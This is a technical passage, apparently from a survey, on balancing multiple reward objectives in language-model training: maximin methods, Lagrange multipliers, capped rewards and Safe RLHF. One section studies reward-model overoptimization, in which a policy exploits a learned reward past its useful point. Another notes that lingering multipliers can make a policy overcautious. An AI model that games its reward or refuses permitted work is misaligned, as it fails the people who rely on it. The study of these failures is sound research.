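Park and colleagues fix this by adding a reward for randomness (entropy), which makes the best policy for given weights unique. A KL penalty does the same for language models. If the starting model produces A, B and C equally often and the penalty has weight 0.1, the best policy under equal weights produces A and B 42% of the time each and C 16%. Both average rewards are then 0.48, close to the best possible 0.5.

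### Training for the worst-off group

An early application to language models came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their concern was that one reward model trained on everybody's preferences would mostly reflect the majority. They proved that its parameters differ from those that suit group u by at least

ε(1 − η_u) / (4D)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, η_u is its share of the raters and D limits the size of the reward model's features. For the same ε, the bound is nine times as high for a group that makes up 10% of raters as for one that makes up 90%.

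The method first groups the raters by assigning each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retraining each model on its own raters, and repeating both steps. It then trains the policy with PPO. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy on that group's reward alone, giving that group a weight of one and the others a weight of zero.

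In the main experiments, GPT-4 imitated raters from pairs of groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often the trained policies beat the starting model, Tulu2-7B, according to each group's preferences:

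| Training | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, groups equal in size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The 15-point gain for the minority overstates the effect of maximin training, because half of the raters for MaxMin-RLHF came from each group. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal groups, MaxMin-RLHF gained 1.5 and 8 points on this pair of groups, and between 0.8 and 2.9 points on two other pairs. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

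Choosing the worst-off group also requires comparing averages from separately trained reward models, so a group could appear worst off only because its model has a lower zero point. *MPO* (2025) objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

### When one task takes all the weight

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, applied the maximin objective to reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They start from a compromise, which is to maximize the average over K tasks while keeping the gap between any two tasks within ε. From this they derive

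max over π of min over z of Σ_k z_k J_k(π) + ε · ½ Σ_k |z_k − 1/K|

where the z_k are task weights that add up to one. The second term charges the adversary ε for each unit of weight that it moves away from equality. Moving weight from one task to another therefore pays only if the gap between them exceeds ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the strict maximin objective, and a large ε gives the plain average. Ramesh and colleagues also require the weights to be non-negative. Without that condition, the method could close a gap by making the best task worse.

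Adapting the weights requires a measure of performance on each task. GRPO's objective can't provide this because it is zero both when every answer to a prompt is wrong and when every answer is right, so Ramesh and colleagues used each task's average reward instead. With ε = 0, the weight on the worst task rose quickly towards one and stayed there until another task became the worst. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, got almost no weight for most of the run.

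Their remedy replaces J_k in the weight update with

s_k = I_k + λ J_k

where I_k is the latest improvement in the task's GRPO objective. A task gains weight if it has a low reward, has stopped improving, or both. A weak task that is already improving quickly gets less. A high λ brings back the strict focus on the worst task.

A second problem is that a task's share of the useful batch may not match its weight, because some tasks have many more groups without a gradient than others. In one run, the pattern-recognition task ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 0.45 of the useful batch. Ramesh and colleagues therefore wrote a sampler that discards groups without a gradient and draws replacements until the batch has the intended proportions or the sampler reaches a limit on attempts.

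They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, ARC and Zebra logic puzzles. DAPO, the strongest baseline, also discards groups without a gradient, but it doesn't control the proportions of the tasks:

| Training | Accuracy on the worst task |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 30.3% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | 41.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% |
| Equal weights with the new sampler | 54.6% |
| Multi-Task GRPO (adaptive weights and new sampler) | 58.8% |

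Most of the 28-point gain over GRPO seems to come from avoiding useless groups. Adaptive weights added 4.2 points when used with the sampler. Without the sampler, they improved performance on the worst task but lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%.

With nine tasks (three difficulty levels per puzzle), Multi-Task GRPO reached 46.3% accuracy on the worst task at λ = 1.2, about 16 percentage points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Average accuracy fell as λ increased. A more varied test with Qwen2.5-7B combined ARC with mathematics, chemistry and physics questions. Worst-task accuracy in that test was 37.6% for Multi-Task GRPO, 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO.

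The extra sampling made each step about 10% slower than DAPO's in the three-task experiment. After 80 hours of training, a version with λ = 0.2 still scored higher than DAPO on the worst task (53.6% versus 43.2%) and slightly higher on average.

A simpler fix for the collapse is to pull the weights back towards equality. With three tasks, this did about as well on the worst task and gave a higher average. It did less well with nine tasks, where a strong pull lowered worst-task accuracy below DAPO's.

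All these tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so their average rewards are on the same scale. However, the task with the lowest average may be harder than the others. If the model can't improve at that task, a strict maximin objective wastes nearly all of the training on it.

### Thresholds and Lagrange multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the designer decide how much of each component is enough. One objective, J₀, remains open-ended, and the others get thresholds:

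maximize J₀(π), subject to J_i(π) ≥ θ_i for every i

For example, J₀ could be helpfulness, with a threshold of 0.9 for average safety. The usual method gives each constraint a *Lagrange multiplier* μ_i ≥ 0 and trains the policy on

J₀(π) + Σ_i μ_i (J_i(π) − θ_i)

After each round, the multipliers change in proportion to the shortfall:

μ_i ← max(0, μ_i + η(θ_i − J_i))

A multiplier rises while its component is below the threshold and falls once the component is above it. If the policy can stay above the threshold without the multiplier's added weight, the multiplier reaches zero and training concentrates on J₀. Under a maximin objective, by contrast, the weights always add up to one, so training keeps trying to raise the lowest component, however good it already is.

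The multiplier keeps pushing the policy toward safety even after the policy meets the threshold. Suppose average safety is 0.7 for ten rounds, with a threshold of 0.9 and η = 0.5. The multiplier rises by 0.1 each round, from zero to 1.0. If safety then stays at 0.95, the multiplier falls by only 0.025 per round and takes 40 rounds to return to zero. Meanwhile, the policy may become overcautious. If safety later falls back below the threshold, the cycle starts again.

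### Capping a component

A simpler way to end the pressure is to stop counting a component's score above its threshold, so that the policy maximizes

J₀(π) + c Σ_i min(J_i(π), θ_i)

where c is a fixed weight. This is the same as using a multiplier that jumps straight to c when the component is below its threshold and to zero when it is above, apart from a constant. It can't lag behind the policy, but it also can't grow beyond c. If each point of safety costs three points of helpfulness and c is 2, the policy does better by missing the safety threshold. A true Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until it exceeded 3.

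*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty of this kind, which applies only while the expected cost is over the limit. It argues that the guarantees for Lagrange multipliers hold only for the average of the policies visited during training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible. It proves that, with the fixed penalty, the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most a chosen amount.

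A designer can also cap individual scores, using min(r_i(x, y), θ_i) as part of each output's reward. Two outputs with safety scores of 0.8 and 1.0 average 0.9, which meets a threshold of 0.9. With each score capped at 0.9, the average falls to 0.85, because the second output's excess no longer makes up for the first's shortfall. High helpfulness can still compensate for low safety within the same output, which a minimum over the components would prevent.

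The factor (1 − s)^γ that Wang and colleagues added to GDPO in 2026 works like a gradual cap that needs no threshold.

### Stopping before a reward misleads

Thresholds can also protect against overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a learned reward is useful only up to some level, called its *proxy point*. They tried to bring each component reward to its proxy point and no further.

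The experiment used GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured the overlap in wording with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of several other measures of text quality and variety replaced human ratings. Training on either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it. Because the rewards were correlated, the best combination of reward levels differed from the two separate proxy points, the levels at which the average peaked when training on each reward alone.

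They compared several ways to use the thresholds:

- **At least the threshold.** Stay as close as possible to the starting model, with each reward at or above its proxy point.
- **Exactly the threshold.** The same, but with multipliers that can become negative, so that training pushes a reward down if it goes too high.
- **At most the threshold.** Maximize the weighted sum of rewards, with each reward at or below its proxy point.

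The first two methods outperformed ordinary PPO with tuned weights. The exact version did slightly better than the first, perhaps because the intent reward rose past its proxy point in the first. The exact version differs from a cap, which removes the reward for going higher but doesn't push the policy back down. The third method did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

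The results depended on precise thresholds. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, the same number that Moskovitz and colleagues allowed for tuning PPO's weights. They also developed a version that searches for thresholds within a single run, but it still has to measure true quality occasionally, which taking the minimum over an ensemble does not require during training.

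The multipliers were also unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues limited their range and used little momentum when updating them. Otherwise, the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met a constraint. When Dai and colleagues later ran this method with a learned reward model, as a baseline for BSPO, they found that the function limiting the range caused the same kind of delay, so they replaced it with clipping.

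### Average cost and individual harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of constraints for language models. Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the team trained a reward model on the helpfulness data and a cost model on the harmlessness data. The harmlessness data included both comparisons between responses and labels marking each response as safe or harmful. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means safe.

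The goal was a policy whose every response has a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, Safe RLHF replaces it with a limit on the average:

E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

where C is the cost and d is a safety margin. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, so they satisfy the constraint with d = 0 even though one response is very harmful. A larger d makes such cases rarer but doesn't exclude them.

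Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced Alpaca-7B's share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human raters, who also found the final model more helpful. Each round included new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had used to try to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint explains only part of the improvement. Comparing Safe RLHF with training that uses a fixed weight on the cost is a better test of the multiplier. Of the seven weights tried, from 0.01 to 100, the very low and very high ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did, with GPT-4 as the judge.

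Several later methods tighten or replace the constraint on average cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety separately for each prompt and response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the policy to be safe with high probability. Its safety tests use a trained cost model, so they would miss a harmful response that this model rates as safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.

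### Multipliers inside GRPO

GRPO complicates the use of multipliers because it divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that a component's effective weight is its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the combined reward's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group of 16 outputs solve the task and one output breaks a safety rule. The standard deviations are 0.50 for the task and 0.24 for the safety rule, so with equal multipliers the safety rule has about half the influence of the task. Raising one multiplier also changes the combined reward's standard deviation, and with it the influence of every other component.

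Girgis and colleagues therefore convert each component to z-scores before applying the multipliers. They acknowledge that this no longer optimizes exactly the original constrained objective. Each cost is 1 if an output breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the thresholds are easy to interpret as maximum violation rates. In a grid world where an agent had to limit both stepping on lava and running low on battery to 1%, applying the multipliers after the z-scores made learning more stable than applying them before.

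Standard results for multipliers guarantee only that the averages over a run converge, as Moskovitz and colleagues noted, so the policy itself may keep alternating. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this by predicting the next change in the policy and the multipliers when updating them, and proves that the final policy also converges. This matters because developers normally deploy the final policy, not a mixture of earlier ones.

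### Comparable scales or feasible thresholds

The methods ask different things of the designer and fail differently when a goal is out of reach:

| Method | What the designer must supply | If one component can't improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of per-output minima | Comparable scores | It limits the reward of every output on which it is lowest |
| Minimum of averages | Comparable averages | It takes nearly all the weight |
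| Lagrange multipliers | An attainable threshold for each component | Its multiplier keeps rising if the threshold is too high |
| Capped sum | A threshold and a weight for each component | It falls short, and the others still count |

Constraints don't need a common scale. If a designer scores safety from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the threshold changes from 0.9 to 90 and the same policies remain acceptable. The best multiplier becomes a hundred times smaller, and its update speed may need adjusting. Under a maximin objective, the same change would make the safety score far higher than every other component's, so it would no longer affect training.

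Thresholds, however, may be impossible to meet together. With outputs A, B and C, no policy can average 0.6 on both components, so the multipliers would keep rising and the open-ended objective J₀ would lose its influence. Limiting the multipliers' range would stop them from growing, but J₀ would still be neglected. A maximin objective would still lead to the even mix, which averages 0.5 on each component.

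A designer can therefore use the two approaches in sequence. The first step is to choose units in which a one-point shortfall matters equally on every component, then maximize the smallest margin, min_i (J_i − θ_i). If the best attainable margin is negative, as it is here at −0.1, the designer has to lower at least one threshold. If it is positive, the designer can fix the thresholds and improve J₀ while still meeting them.
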